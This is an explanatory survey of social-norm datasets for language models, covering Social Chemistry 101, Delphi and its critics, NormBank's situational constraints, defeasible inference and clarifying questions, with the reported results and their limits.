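# Situational and Cultural Norm Banks for Evaluating and Adapting Language Models

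## What a norm bank is and why single verdicts fell short

A norm bank is a large dataset of social norms, or of people's judgments of behaviour, that researchers use to train and test language models. An entry can be as short as "it is rude to run a blender at 5am". People rely on thousands of such expectations without stating them, and a program that talks with people, advises them or acts for them will blunder without them. Early banks attached one verdict to each action. Later banks also record the situation in which a verdict holds, and some record the culture.

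A social norm is an expectation about behaviour that the members of a group share. Social psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people do, from injunctive norms, which are what people approve of. In a littered park, the descriptive norm is to litter, though most people who do so may disapprove of it. Norm banks mostly contain judgements of approval and disapproval. Their builders often call their work "descriptive" in a different sense, meaning that it records people's moral opinions without ruling on what is right. Much of the argument over norm banks is about whether that claim is true.

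Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the hypothesis, is true, false or undetermined given another text, the premise. If the premise is "Ana is mowing her lawn at midnight", then "Ana is asleep" is false and "Ana has neighbours" is undetermined. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples of one task.

Accuracy is the share of answers that a model gets right. It can be misleadingly high when one answer dominates the test. If 95 of 100 actions are acceptable, a model that calls everything acceptable scores 95 percent without finding any of the five unacceptable ones. F1 guards against this by combining precision and recall. For a given label, precision (P) is the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the true cases that the model found. F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which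 ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either P or R is low. The model that calls everything acceptable has an F1 of 0 on the label "unacceptable". Micro-F1 pools the decisions on all labels before calculating F1.

### Rules of thumb

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) catalogues 292,000 rules of thumb. Each is a norm in one short sentence that joins a judgment ("it is rude") to an action ("running a blender at 5am"). The team started from 104,000 one-sentence situations. Of these, 32,000 were titles of posts on the Reddit forum r/confessions and 30,000 were titles from r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Another 30,000 were sentences from ROCStories, a collection of very short everyday stories, and 12,000 were headlines from the American advice column Dear Abby.

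Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, then wrote one to five rules for each situation. For "punching a friend who stole from me", the paper lists four: it is unacceptable to injure a person, people should not steal, it is bad to betray a friend, and it is OK to want revenge. So the rules for one situation can conflict and concern different people.

Workers were told to write as if explaining good behaviour to a five-year-old. Each rule had to make sense without the situation that prompted it and be general enough to reuse. For example, a rule against refusing to share your mac and cheese with your younger brother was too specific. The average rule is about ten words long, and 260,000 of the 292,000 rules are unique.

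Workers then broke each rule down. For example, one rule for the situation of wanting to call the police on a neighbour is "it is expected that you report a crime". The worker first separated the action, "reporting a crime", from the judgment, "it is expected", and then answered a series of questions, some about the rule and some about the action alone. Forbes and colleagues count 12 dimensions in all. Besides the action, which the worker writes out, they describe these eleven labels.

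| Label | Question, for this rule | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the rule | Who should heed it, the narrator or the neighbour? | Anyone in the situation |
| Category | What kind of rule is it? | Morality or ethics; social norm; advice; "it is what it is" |
| Moral foundations | Which moral themes fit it? | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity, each paired with its opposite |
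| Agreement with the rule | How many people would agree with it? | Five bands, from almost no one to over 90% |
| Person acting | Whose action would the reporting be? | Anyone in the situation |
| Whether the action happens | Is that person reporting a crime here? | Five steps, from explicitly not to explicitly so |
| Agency | Does a person do this or undergo it? | Agency; experience |
| Social judgment | How does the rule rate reporting a crime? | Five steps, from very bad to very good |
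| Agreement with the judgment | How many people would rate it that way? | The same five bands |
| Legality | How legal is it where you live? | Legal; tolerated or dependent on circumstances; illegal |
| Cultural pressure | How much pressure do you feel for or against it? | Five steps, from strongly against to strongly for |

For the social judgment, workers must record the rule's own verdict, whatever their own view. Those who disagree mark low agreement, which lets the bank include a fringe opinion and flag it as one. Some rules were broken down several times, for a total of 365,000 breakdowns with more than 4.5 million separate annotations.

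The labels in this scheme don't record the time of day, the place, or what change would reverse the judgment. The "5am" in the blender rule appears only in the rule's text. If running a blender at noon is fine, someone has to write a second rule for that case, and nothing links the two.

The workers were also a narrow group. All 137 had passed a paid qualification, 89 percent identified as white, and 94 percent had spent at least ten years in the United States. Forbes and colleagues therefore limit the bank to English-speaking cultures in North America.

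To test what models could learn from the bank, the team fine-tuned several language models to write rules for situations they had not seen in training. In a harder version of the test, the models also had to match labels that human workers had chosen. Human raters gave the rules written by Google's T5 2.77 out of 3 for relevance, against 1.20 for rules drawn at random. The models were worse at matching the labels. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL reached a micro-F1 of 0.90 on agency, but this means little because random rules reached 0.84. It scored 0.42 on cultural pressure and 0.28 on whether the person in the situation was doing the thing judged. The models wrote relevant rules but often got wrong how a rule applied to the situation.

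### From rules to verdicts

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) moved from writing rules to judging actions. Its model, Delphi, takes a description of any everyday action and returns a verdict. To train Delphi, the researchers assembled the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million examples from five existing datasets.

| Question format | Source | Examples |
|---|---|---|
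| Free-form | Social Chemistry 101 | 971,620 |
| Free-form | Moral Stories: short stories with one moral and one immoral action | 144,000 |
| Free-form | Social Bias Inference Corpus: social media posts with labels for offensiveness | 28,242 |
| Free-form | ETHICS: brief everyday scenarios with uncontroversial answers | 20,948 |
| Yes/no | Rules of thumb from Social Chemistry 101 | 477,514 |
| Relative | Scruples: pairs of actions to compare | 28,296 |

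In the free-form format, the model receives an action, sometimes with its situation or the person's intention. It labels the action positive, negative or discretionary (a matter of personal choice) and adds a phrase such as "it's rude". In the yes/no format, it receives a whole moral statement, for instance that women cannot be scientists, and responds with agreement or disagreement. In the relative format, it chooses the more acceptable of two actions. The team regards this kind of comparison as outside Delphi's intended use.

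The bank's 1.7 million entries come from far fewer separate human opinions, most of them from the same small and mostly white American workforce. By the counts in the table, about 87 percent of the bank derives from Social Chemistry 101. The team multiplied its material by presenting the same action as a statement and as a question, with and without the surrounding situation, and in deliberately varied grammar. It produced the yes/no items largely automatically, by pairing rules of thumb with copies that reversed the judgment.

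Jiang and colleagues made Delphi by fine-tuning a model called Unicorn on the norm bank, which took about 72 hours. Unicorn is the largest version of T5, with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), already fine-tuned on sets of commonsense questions.

In the headline comparison, Delphi judged 92.8 percent of unseen examples correctly, against 60.2 percent for GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. The two figures measure slightly different things. Delphi's equals the average of its two scores from human raters, who judged its written phrases, while GPT-3's equals the average of two automatic scores for choosing between two labels with no examples to learn from. With 30 worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 reached 82.8 percent on human ratings, which makes for a fairer comparison and narrows the gap considerably. On the strict three-way choice between positive, discretionary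 and negative, Delphi scored 80.4 percent and GPT-3 scored 49.9 percent, compared with 40.6 percent for always choosing the most common label.

All these test items came from the same bank as the training data, so the team also wrote a harder test by hand, with 259 actions in varied contexts. Delphi scored 88.7 percent, compared with 75.4 percent for the better of two GPT-3 set-ups. Both models judged mowing the lawn at night negatively, but only Delphi's judgment changed when the description added that the person lives in the middle of nowhere. A further experiment suggests that this flexibility came from including detailed situations in the training data. A smaller model trained on 1 percent of the bank, with a mix of bare and detailed situations, outperformed one trained only on bare situations, even though the bare set was about seven times larger.

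The paper reports that this flexibility was inconsistent. Delphi approved of practising drums at 12:00 and 12:15 but called it rude at 12:30. It judged torturing a cat in secret "cruel" but doing so "if others don't see it" "okay". It even accepted genocide "if it creates jobs". Apparently, a pleasant-sounding phrase could change a verdict even if it had no moral relevance.

### Whether crowd judgments can yield verdicts

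A public demonstration of Delphi received over four million queries, and the project drew sharp criticism. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) objected to the data and, more fundamentally, to learning moral verdicts from a crowd.

They criticize the bank's data for lumping together different kinds of "should". Delphi answered "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is a health matter, and "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee as a Mormon, which is a religious rule. They add that a snippet of text leaves out most of what people respond to. In an experiment they cite, participants resolved moral dilemmas differently when they read them than when they acted them out in virtual reality.

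The deeper objection is to averaging people's moral opinions. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that the average of many people's guesses at the weight of an ox came very close to the true weight. Averaging works there because the ox has a weight that someone can check. Talat and colleagues argue that moral questions have no such answer, so treating them the same way is a category error. Averaging opinions gives the majority's view, and majorities have accepted slavery and, in parts of Europe today, accept discrimination against Roma. Societies revise such views through dissent and debate, but a trained model includes no way for people to contest its judgments.

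They also reject the claim that Delphi merely describes opinion. Telling a user that an action is wrong says how things ought to be, whatever the builders call the exercise. Diversity in the data, which the builders count as a virtue, then becomes a problem, because a survey can report conflicting opinions but a guide to conduct built from them would contradict itself. Another problem is accountability. A crowd worker can defend her own judgment, but once a model has recombined many thousands of judgments into a new one, no person holds it or has to defend it.

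Jiang and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has collected moral opinions since 1981 and reported the dominant ones by country without endorsing them. Treating a dominant opinion as binding requires a further argument. They say that they do not make that argument and do not support using Delphi to guide human decisions.

On contradiction, they answer that moral philosophers routinely begin from conflicting intuitions. In reflective equilibrium, a method the philosopher John Rawls introduced, one adjusts particular judgments and general principles against each other until they fit. Conflicting judgments can therefore still lead to consistent principles, though the team concedes that Delphi does not reconcile them itself. On averaging, they take no position on whether moral questions have true answers. If such answers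 exist, pooled judgments might approach them, as pooled guesses approach the number of marbles in a jar. If not, pooled judgments still show which moral views people share.

The point about contradiction seems right, if limited, but the comparison with a survey is weaker. A survey reports what share of which population holds an opinion, while Delphi returns "it's rude" without either. The team's own distinction also weakens the comparison. They class "people think abandoning babies is bad" as descriptive and "abandoning babies is bad" as prescriptive, and Delphi's answers take the prescriptive form. They also used Delphi to steer a story-writing model by keeping the continuations with the best moral scores, which makes its verdicts a standard even if nobody meant them as advice. As for accountability, the team insists that people should decide when to apply such a model, but that helps only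 as long as someone actually makes that decision.

Both sides accept that models trained on crowd judgments pick up the crowd's prejudices. Jiang and colleagues paired 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities and asked Delphi whether each group has each right. It did not agree in 1.3 percent of cases overall and in about 6 percent of cases involving economic and social standing, such as being poor or homeless. Further training on crowd judgments of some 78,000 queries from the public demonstration, many of them about race, gender or other identities, lowered the overall rate to 0.68 percent. The team takes this as a reason to combine crowd judgments with principles set from above, which concedes part of the critics' case.

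### Verdicts without a situation

Even if Delphi's builders are right about all of this, a verdict on an action without its context can misreport what people think. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NORMBANK*, a bank that attaches circumstances to each norm, point out that Delphi rated yelling and clenching your fists as inappropriate, though this is acceptable for guests on a roller coaster. Delphi also disapproved of breathing heavily, which is fine for an athlete on a running track, and of asking someone personal questions about their sex life, which a doctor may do at a routine checkup.

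They argue that this kind of model, when asked about an action with no setting, assumes the most typical one. In most stories, a person who yells with clenched fists is furious with somebody, and Delphi's answer is reasonable for that person.

The example does not prove that Delphi would have condemned a rider if the query had mentioned the ride. Delphi scored 88.7 percent on the hand-written contexts, which suggests that it could often use such a detail. Ziems and colleagues therefore go too far when they also claim that such models cannot revise a judgment when the facts change, though the drums and cat examples show that Delphi did so unreliably. The larger problem is the question itself, because whether yelling is acceptable has no single right answer.

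Research papers call such norms defeasible, meaning that they hold by default but further facts about the situation can cancel or reverse them. Jiang and colleagues use the word themselves, with the example that killing is wrong but the judgment may change if the killer acted in self-defence or the victim was a mosquito. Their bank pairs many actions with a situation, but it does not systematically record which facts would change a verdict. Yelling at a shop assistant is rude and yelling on a roller coaster is fine, and these judgments are compatible. A bank that allows only one verdict on "yelling" has to drop one of them, and its builders can defend the one they keep only by stating the situation they had in mind.

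## Recording the circumstances in which a norm holds

Each NormBank entry names a setting and a behaviour, lists conditions, which Ziems and colleagues call constraints, and labels the behaviour expected, okay or unexpected under those conditions. In one entry, it is okay to smoke a cigar in a limousine when the smoker is an adult, the other passenger is not a young child and is not bothered by smoke, and the limousine's rules do not forbid it. If the other passenger is seven years old, the entry no longer applies and the label may change.

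### The parts of a situation

Almost any fact could matter to a norm, so the team needed a scheme for choosing which facts to offer annotators. They based it on the work of the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described social life as theatre in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959). In his account, people try to keep up a performance in front of an audience, and each plays a role, such as waiter or customer, in a setting that shapes the performance. The team adds the idea of a script, from the work of Roger Schank and Robert Abelson in the 1970s. People know roughly what is supposed to happen in a restaurant, so they notice when someone doesn't act as their role requires.

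The scheme's name is SCENE, short for Situational Constraints for social Expectations, Norms, and Etiquette. It has five parts.

| Part | What it describes | Examples | Where the options came from | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | The place | Restaurant, bus, elevator | A database of everyday concepts and a collection of labelled film clips | 129 |
| Environment | Conditions in that place | Country, time of day, holiday, noise, crowding, weather | Research on how norms form, then annotators' suggestions | 404 |
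| Role | The person's function there | Waiter, customer | GPT-3 | 928 |
| Attribute | Other facts about the person | Age, religion, diet, being dizzy, being blonde | Research on demographics, plus general adjectives | 578 |
| Behaviour | What the person does | Drinking alcohol, going on a date | GPT-3 | About 113 per setting |

A behaviour can appear in an entry as the action being judged, or as a constraint when the judgement depends on what else the person is doing at the time.

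No ready-made list existed of the roles and behaviours found in a setting such as a casino, so the team used GPT-3 to generate them. They prompted it with "Some roles at a casino:" for roles, and with "Some things you would do" followed by the place for behaviours. They sometimes inserted "never" into the behaviour prompt, which drew out actions that people avoid, and sometimes added a personal attribute ("if you were..."), which drew out less conventional ones. GPT-3 produced an average of 776.5 behaviours per setting, which the team cut to 112.6. They removed repetitions and words such as "never" and "forget to". They also removed "should" and "properly", which would have added a judgment to the description.

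Human annotators supplied the verdicts in the finished bank, though GPT-3 limited which behaviours they could judge. Annotators could add their own constraints but had to start from a behaviour GPT-3 had listed. If GPT-3 didn't list a custom for a place, the bank has no entry on it.

### Writing the conditions for a behaviour

In Social Chemistry 101, workers started with a situation and wrote the norms it brought to mind. Ziems and colleagues reversed the task by giving annotators a setting and a behaviour, and asking them to describe the circumstances in which the behaviour would be expected, those in which it would be okay, and those in which it would be unexpected.

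The reversal was meant to bring out unusual cases. Someone who starts from "a flight" will probably write about seat belts or crying babies, but someone who has to say when carrying a gun on an aeroplane would be expected may think of an air marshal. The team put this case in the quiz that workers had to pass, where the right answer was that carrying a gun on an aeroplane can be expected.

Ziems and colleagues define the three labels as follows:

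- *Expected* means required by duty or anticipated with high probability.
- *Okay* means permitted or anticipated with moderate probability.
- *Unexpected* means forbidden, stigmatised or taboo, or anticipated with very low probability.

Each definition combines an injunctive norm (what people approve of) with a descriptive one (what people actually do). The sample entries apply the label "unexpected" both to a barista talking about sex in a café, which would offend people, and to someone growing tomatoes in a freezing garden without a greenhouse, which would just fail. Because both entries have the same label, a model trained on them does not learn to tell disapproval from rarity.

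Annotators built their conditions from drop-down menus. A constraint has four fields: a category, a name, a relation and a value, such as "environment", "temperature", "is" and "freezing". The relation can also be "is not", and a constraint can concern the person acting or somebody else who is present. Annotators joined constraints with AND to form a group, and joined alternative groups with OR. For example, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected if:

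(the person is a dentist) OR (the person is a patient AND is checking in)

A patient in the dentist's chair matches neither group, so that situation can have a different label. Logicians call an OR of ANDs like this disjunctive normal form.

Another quiz question shows how easily people could get the logic wrong. Workers had to suppose that Judaism, Hinduism, vegan diets and vegetarian diets all rule out shellfish, and then say when eating shrimp in a restaurant is unexpected. The four constraints should be joined with OR, because any one of them is enough to make eating shrimp unexpected. Joining them with AND would describe only a person who is Jewish, Hindu, vegan and vegetarian all at once. To say when eating shrimp is okay, however, the worker has to use AND (not Jewish AND not Hindu AND not vegan AND not vegetarian), because it is okay only if none of the constraints applies.

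Many Hindus eat shrimp, in Bengal for instance, so the quiz example taught workers an outsider's generalisation as fact. The condition for "okay" is also incomplete, because a diner with a shellfish allergy meets all four requirements. An annotator could add a constraint about allergies, but someone could then think of another exception.

### Why a combined verdict does not follow from its parts

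Judging each fact separately and combining the results would require recording fewer situations, but it can give the wrong answer. In an example from Ziems and colleagues, it is typically okay for a waiter to drink soda, and typically okay to drink soda while actively working, but it is not okay for a waiter to drink soda while actively working.

Suppose a program has a rule for combining two verdicts. For the waiter, the rule receives "okay" and "okay" and has to return "unexpected". It is okay for a computer programmer to drink soda, and okay in general to drink soda while working. It is also okay for a programmer to drink soda while working, so here the rule receives the same two verdicts but has to return "okay". A rule that uses only the separate verdicts can't get both cases right, because it must return the same answer for the same inputs. The program also needs information about waiters,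 such as the fact that they work in front of customers.

The separate verdicts mislead because people fill in whatever a description leaves out. They may assume that a waiter drinking soda is on a break, or that someone drinking soda at work is sitting at a desk. Both assumptions are reasonable, but neither fits a waiter who is drinking soda on duty.

Reasoning with defeasible norms is non-monotonic, which means that an added fact can cancel a conclusion. In classical logic, which is monotonic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. For example, if all waiters wear aprons and Sam is a waiter, then Sam wears an apron, and learning that Sam is tired doesn't change that conclusion.

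NormBank's entries are defeasible, meaning that further details about a situation can override them. One annotator could record that drinking soda is okay for a waiter, and another that it is unexpected for a waiter who is working. Both entries fit a waiter on duty. The more specific one should take precedence, but NormBank has no explicit rule for this, so a model has to learn from examples which facts override others.

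No one could list every combination of constraints and behaviours. The environment and attribute menus contain 982 constraints, which make about 480,000 pairs. Combining each pair with each of the roughly 14,500 behaviours gives about seven billion cases with only two constraints each, though many would be irrelevant or impossible. Ziems and colleagues hope that organising the constraints in a hierarchy will help models generalise, so that what a model learns about waiters carries over to baristas. They do not test a version of the bank without the hierarchy, so the hierarchy's contribution is unknown.

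### Size and checks

NormBank contains 155,423 norms, with an average of 2.63 constraints each. The same set of constraints can apply to several behaviours, so there are fewer distinct situations (70,215) than norms. Most constraints concern the person, with attributes making up 36 percent and roles 26 percent. The environment and other behaviours account for 16 percent each.

Annotators could type in a constraint if the menus lacked the one they wanted. About 94 percent of constraints fitted the SCENE categories, and 69 percent used a value from a menu. Annotators typed their own value in 9 percent of cases for roles and 59 percent for behaviours. The low figure for roles suggests that GPT-3's lists of roles were good. But annotators may have chosen menu values partly for convenience, because picking from a menu is quicker than typing and the team paid a bonus for every constraint.

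The team screened, trained and checked its workers more carefully than is common in crowdsourcing. Recruits had to live in the United States, have a record of at least 100 tasks with 98 percent accepted, and get five of six quiz questions right on the first attempt. They then entered a trial round and moved on after three good submissions. The team wrote 75 to 200 words of feedback on each of the round's 2,502 submissions. Later, it flagged workers whose answers hardly varied and audited three random samples of 250. Median pay was $30 an hour.

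Other people rated a sample of the resulting entries, counting a situation as correct if the constraints led to the label. By majority vote, only 55 percent of the situations were correct.

Ziems and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in people's age, profession and worldview. In their example, one annotator, who was probably familiar with the holiday tradition of Pithi Srang Preah, marked honouring your ancestors as normal for Cambodians on Cambodian New Year. Another annotator, who did not know the tradition, marked the same behaviour as unexpected. If most raters do not know the tradition, a majority vote will reject a correct entry. The 55 percent therefore partly measures how well an entry matches what most American raters already know. Raters could also accept a false belief about Cambodia if enough of them shared it.

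Differences in background cannot explain all of the failures, though, because some situations contradicted themselves, which is a mistake in any culture. Raters found only 82.5 percent of the situations sensible, meaning that all the constraints could be true at once. If they judged none of the others correct, incoherent situations account for 17.5 of the 45 percentage points of failure. The remaining 27.5 points reflect some mixture of cultural knowledge, differing opinion and error, but the paper does not give the proportions.

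The team argues that agreement between annotators is a poor test of a creative task. This is fair for the writing stage, where two people could describe different situations and both be right. But the team also writes that the norms in NormBank have answers on which a majority can agree, which is hard to reconcile with the 55 percent. Anyone who uses the bank as an answer key should expect many of its answers to be disputed. The team released the annotators' responses to surveys on political leaning and moral views alongside the data to help later researchers study these disagreements.

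### Extending the bank with models

Because people could never write enough entries, the team tested two ways for models to add more. They reserved 10 percent of the norms for testing and made sure no combination of setting and behaviour appeared in both the training and test data.

In the classification test, a model received a behaviour with its situation and had to choose the label. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 with 125 million parameters, did best of three models, with an F1 of 72.1 out of 100 and an accuracy of 75.4 percent. This result suggests that RoBERTa used the situational constraints, because a model that ignored them would give a behaviour the same label in every situation, and the annotators had deliberately written situations that called for different labels. But Ziems and colleagues go too far in calling classification a reliable way to expand the bank. At this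 accuracy, about one in four new labels would be wrong by the bank's own standard, and raters also rejected many of the bank's existing entries.

In the generation test, a model received the setting, the behaviour and the label, and had to write constraints that would make the label true. The team fine-tuned several models, and the best of these was BART, a text-generating model with 406 million parameters. They also tested two versions of GPT-3, davinci-002 and davinci-003, by giving them seven example entries without fine-tuning. Raters judged the models' constraints the same way as the human entries.

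| Writer | Constraints per situation | Situations sensible | Situations correct | Constraints that reflect a social expectation | Constraints relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 2.68 | 82.5% | 55.0% | 72.9% | 81.7% |
| BART | 1.62 | 100% | 46.0% | 91.9% | 97.0% |
| GPT-3 davinci-002 | 5.31 | 87.3% | 49.0% | 90.5% | 83.5% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 2.34 | 95.0% | 61.1% | 91.8% | 87.8% |

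Davinci-003 scored six points higher than the American annotators on American norms, but that lead is small enough to be chance, even with the 300 rated cases per writer that the paper reports. The team had also pushed the human annotators towards unusual situations, which are harder to get right and easier for a rater to doubt. Ziems and colleagues found that GPT-3's situations were more typical and often left out details that mattered. For instance, GPT-3 wrote that a homeowner is expected to leave the backyard gate open. BART added that the homeowner might be working outside, which gives a reason for leaving it open.

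The payment scheme may have lowered the human scores too. Workers who earn more for each constraint have a reason to add ones that are irrelevant or contradict the others, which would fit the low human scores for relevance and for sensible situations. The number of constraints alone cannot explain these scores, because davinci-002 produced twice as many as the annotators, and its constraints contradicted each other less often.

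### Whether the knowledge carries over to other tasks

The team also tested whether training on NormBank helped a model with other social questions. They took the RoBERTa model that had learned to label norms and fine-tuned it on each of four tasks. For comparison, they did the same with a RoBERTa that had no such earlier training and with versions first trained on one of two question-answering datasets.

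Two of the tasks, Anecdotes and Dilemmas, come from Scruples, one of the datasets in Delphi's norm bank. In Anecdotes, the model makes moral judgments about real-life stories, and in Dilemmas it chooses between two actions. The other two, Social IQa and CosmosQA, are multiple-choice datasets that were also used for the alternative earlier training. Social IQa questions are about people's motives and reactions, and CosmosQA questions are about causes and effects in everyday situations. The figures are percent accuracies, averaged over five runs.

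| Task | No earlier training | After NormBank | After Social IQa | After CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | 64.3 | 71.1 | 70.9 | 67.4 |
| Anecdotes | 68.3 | 68.7 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| Social IQa | 59.9 | 64.2 | not applicable | 64.1 |
| CosmosQA | 59.8 | 61.2 | 63.5 | not applicable |

The large gain on Dilemmas from NormBank is only 0.2 points bigger than the gain from Social IQa, which does not list the conditions under which norms hold. Most of the improvement could therefore come from extra training on social questions of any kind. The gain on Anecdotes is statistically significant but tiny, and the gains on the two question-answering sets are not significant. Training a model on NormBank with the constraints removed or shuffled would show whether the recorded situations made a difference, but the team did not report such an experiment.

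### What later work has taken from NormBank

These results date from 2023 and come from models far weaker than today's. No 2026 model seems to have a published score on NormBank's original tests. Later researchers have mostly borrowed NormBank's design or material. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), which trains language models to pursue goals in simulated social encounters, samples topics from NormBank and two other datasets to generate practice scenarios. CALI, a later test of culturally aware inference, reuses some NormBank items.

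NormBank's format has limited its reuse. In *Multi-Cultural Norm Base*, Pham, Qu and colleagues (2024) compared versions of the Llama 3 model trained on different norm datasets, but they left NormBank out of a test in which the models wrote rules of thumb. The other datasets state each norm in a sentence, while NormBank stores a structured set of factors. Pham, Qu and colleagues also point out that building a norm bank by hand is slow and costly.

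In *Can I introduce my boyfriend to my grandmother?*, Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues (2024) collected 1,699 norms from Iran and, following NormBank, labelled each one expected, normal or taboo. "Normal" covers behaviour that people tolerate but do not necessarily prefer, and models have had trouble predicting this label. In October 2024, the team told OpenAI's GPT-4o that the norms came from Iran and asked it to label them. It reached an F1 of 0.79 on "expected" and 0.81 on "taboo", but only 0.19 on "normal". In the main experiments, none of the six models tested scored above 0.45 on "normal".

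The problem may lie partly with the label "okay". The three Iranian annotators often disagreed about "normal" as well. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement, they scored 76 for "taboo", 58 for "expected" and 38 for "normal". NormBank's "okay" is a similarly uncertain middle category. Ziems and colleagues give only an overall F1 for RoBERTa, so it is unclear whether "okay" lowered it.

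More recent evidence suggests that following a stated condition is no longer the main difficulty. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for models that control household robots, includes a test that reverses the house rules to check whether a model that behaved well was reading the rules or relying on custom. Of 57 cases in which a model had passed an episode under the original rules, the same model also passed under the reversed rules in 56. The sample covers only 11 episodes and excludes every case in which a model failed under the original rules.

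The robots' task was also easier than NormBank's in that a house rule specifies what to do, while a NormBank situation gives only the facts, and the model must judge whether the behavior is acceptable. The model isn't told that it is wrong for the waiter on duty to drink soda. A model that follows every rule it is given could still fail to see that being on duty matters.

### Limits of the bank

Everyone who wrote NormBank's entries spoke English and lived in the United States in 2022. The menu lists 195 countries, but an entry about Cambodia records what someone living in the United States knew or believed about Cambodia. The environment part of SCENE supplies 16 percent of all constraints, and country is only one kind of constraint within it. Ziems and colleagues describe country as a proxy for regional differences in culture, but it is a rough proxy because customs differ between the regions,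 religions and generations of a single country. Saffari and colleagues describe NormBank as a catalogue of norms in the United States, which seems the safest way to read it.

NormBank's team has no data on how quickly the entries go out of date. They also admit that some situations do not fit the format. A person may know when a joke at a funeral is welcome but be unable to express it as a list of conditions joined by AND and OR, or the list may be too long to be practical. *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Context Grounding of Conversations* (2024) also criticizes NormBank for taking its norms from a list of broad scenarios rather than from real conversations, where people reveal norms in how they treat one another.

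NormBank's structure makes prejudiced entries easier to find. About a quarter of the norms mention a country or a personal characteristic such as age, gender, race or religion, and these are the entries most likely to contain prejudice. A researcher can select and inspect every entry with a constraint on religion, for example, whereas in a bank of free-form sentences they would have to search by wording. Ziems and colleagues suggest giving the people affected by a norm control over checking it.

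The NormBank paper forbids using its data as advice. Anyone who wants the data must sign an agreement that confirms this and rules out using it for mockery, discrimination or hate speech. The paper describes the bank as a record of what people observe and therefore uses the word "unexpected" rather than "wrong", though its definition of "unexpected" includes behaviour that is forbidden or taboo. It also argues that a language model that ignores situations altogether may be just as dangerous. The agreement binds the researchers who download the data, but not the people who later talk to a model trained on it. If such a model tells someone that a behaviour is unexpected at a funeral, that person will probably take it as advice.

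## How a new fact strengthens or overturns a judgment

A NormBank entry gives the label for one complete description of a situation. In a conversation, facts arrive one at a time, and each may support or undermine a judgment the listener has already formed. *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a task for language models called defeasible natural language inference.

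If a glass falls, most people infer that it broke. They become less sure when they learn that it fell onto a pile of laundry. Ordinary NLI cannot capture this change, because "the glass broke" is undetermined both before and after we learn about the laundry.

### Strengtheners and weakeners

The task adds an update U to the usual premise P and hypothesis H. An update is a further fact that is consistent with P. It is a weakener if a person who knows P would most likely find H less likely to be true after learning U, and a strengthener if the person would find H more likely. If p stands for how probable the person considers something, then:

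- U is a weakener if p(H | P, U) < p(H | P)
- U is a strengthener if p(H | P, U) > p(H | P)

H is defeasible if at least one weakener exists.

Rudinger and colleagues collected updates for photo captions, everyday events and about 9,850 rules of thumb from Social Chemistry 101. In the last part, which they call δ-SOCIAL, the rule is the hypothesis and there is no premise. A rule such as "it is good to respect your parents" is not an event that can be more or less likely, so the team asked crowd workers to support the rule's judgment by continuing it with "especially if..." (a strengthener) or undermine it with "unless..." (a weakener).

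The rule about respecting parents shows how one update can strengthen a judgment and another can weaken it. Someone who hears only the rule will probably imagine ordinary, well-meaning parents. "Your parents want what's right for you" is a strengthener because it confirms that assumption and gives a reason for the respect. "Your parents are abusive and hurtful towards you" is a weakener because it contradicts the assumption and removes the reason. A person can accept this second update and still think that most people should respect their parents.

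A sentence such as "your parents live in a flat" would neither strengthen nor weaken the judgment. The classification task's only labels are strengthener and weakener, so a model can do well on it without having to recognise that a fact is irrelevant.

Five workers wrote updates for each rule, about 95,800 in all, and were not allowed to simply restate or negate the rule. Three other workers then rated each update and were free to disagree with the writer's intention. They agreed with the writer on 90 percent of strengtheners and 85 percent of weakeners.

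Workers could also say that no update was possible. The released dataset, *Defeasible-NLI* (2020), keeps those cases, but the team left them out of its experiments. The scores therefore don't show whether a model can recognise a judgment that no further fact would overturn. Delphi failed in this way when it accepted genocide "if it creates jobs".

### Recognising an update and writing one

In the classification test, a fine-tuned RoBERTa labelled 86.2 percent of δ-SOCIAL updates correctly, close to the human score of 87.6 percent. A version that saw only the update, without the rule, still reached 71.6 percent, while always choosing the more common label would give 51.6 percent. More than half of RoBERTa's advantage over that baseline therefore required no knowledge of the rule. Workers who write thousands of sentences develop habits of wording, and a model can learn to predict labels from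 those habits instead of reasoning about the rule.

Rudinger and colleagues put more weight on a generation test, in which a model receives a rule and writes an update that strengthens or weakens it. Human raters accepted 87 percent of the updates written by people, 68 percent of those by GPT-2 XL, and 34 percent of those by BART. One good update weakened the rule that it is rude to point out someone's weight problem by making the speaker a nutritionist. In a bad case, a model asked to strengthen "it is wrong to kill an animal" wrote "You are trying to save the life of a child."

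The models often confused facts that strengthen a judgment with facts that weaken it. The team compared the five best strengtheners and the five best weakeners that each model wrote for the same rule. The two lists shared at least one identical sentence in 98 percent of cases for BART and 34 percent for GPT-2. A sentence cannot both support and undermine the same judgment, so these models had often learned which topics are relevant to a rule without learning whether a given fact supports or undermines it.

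### Asking for the missing fact

*ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to ask the question whose possible answers would most change Delphi's verdict. For example, offering someone coffee is usually nice, but the verdict might depend on whether that person is a colleague or a toddler. "Who did you offer it to?" is therefore a useful question, while "When did you offer it?" is unlikely to matter.

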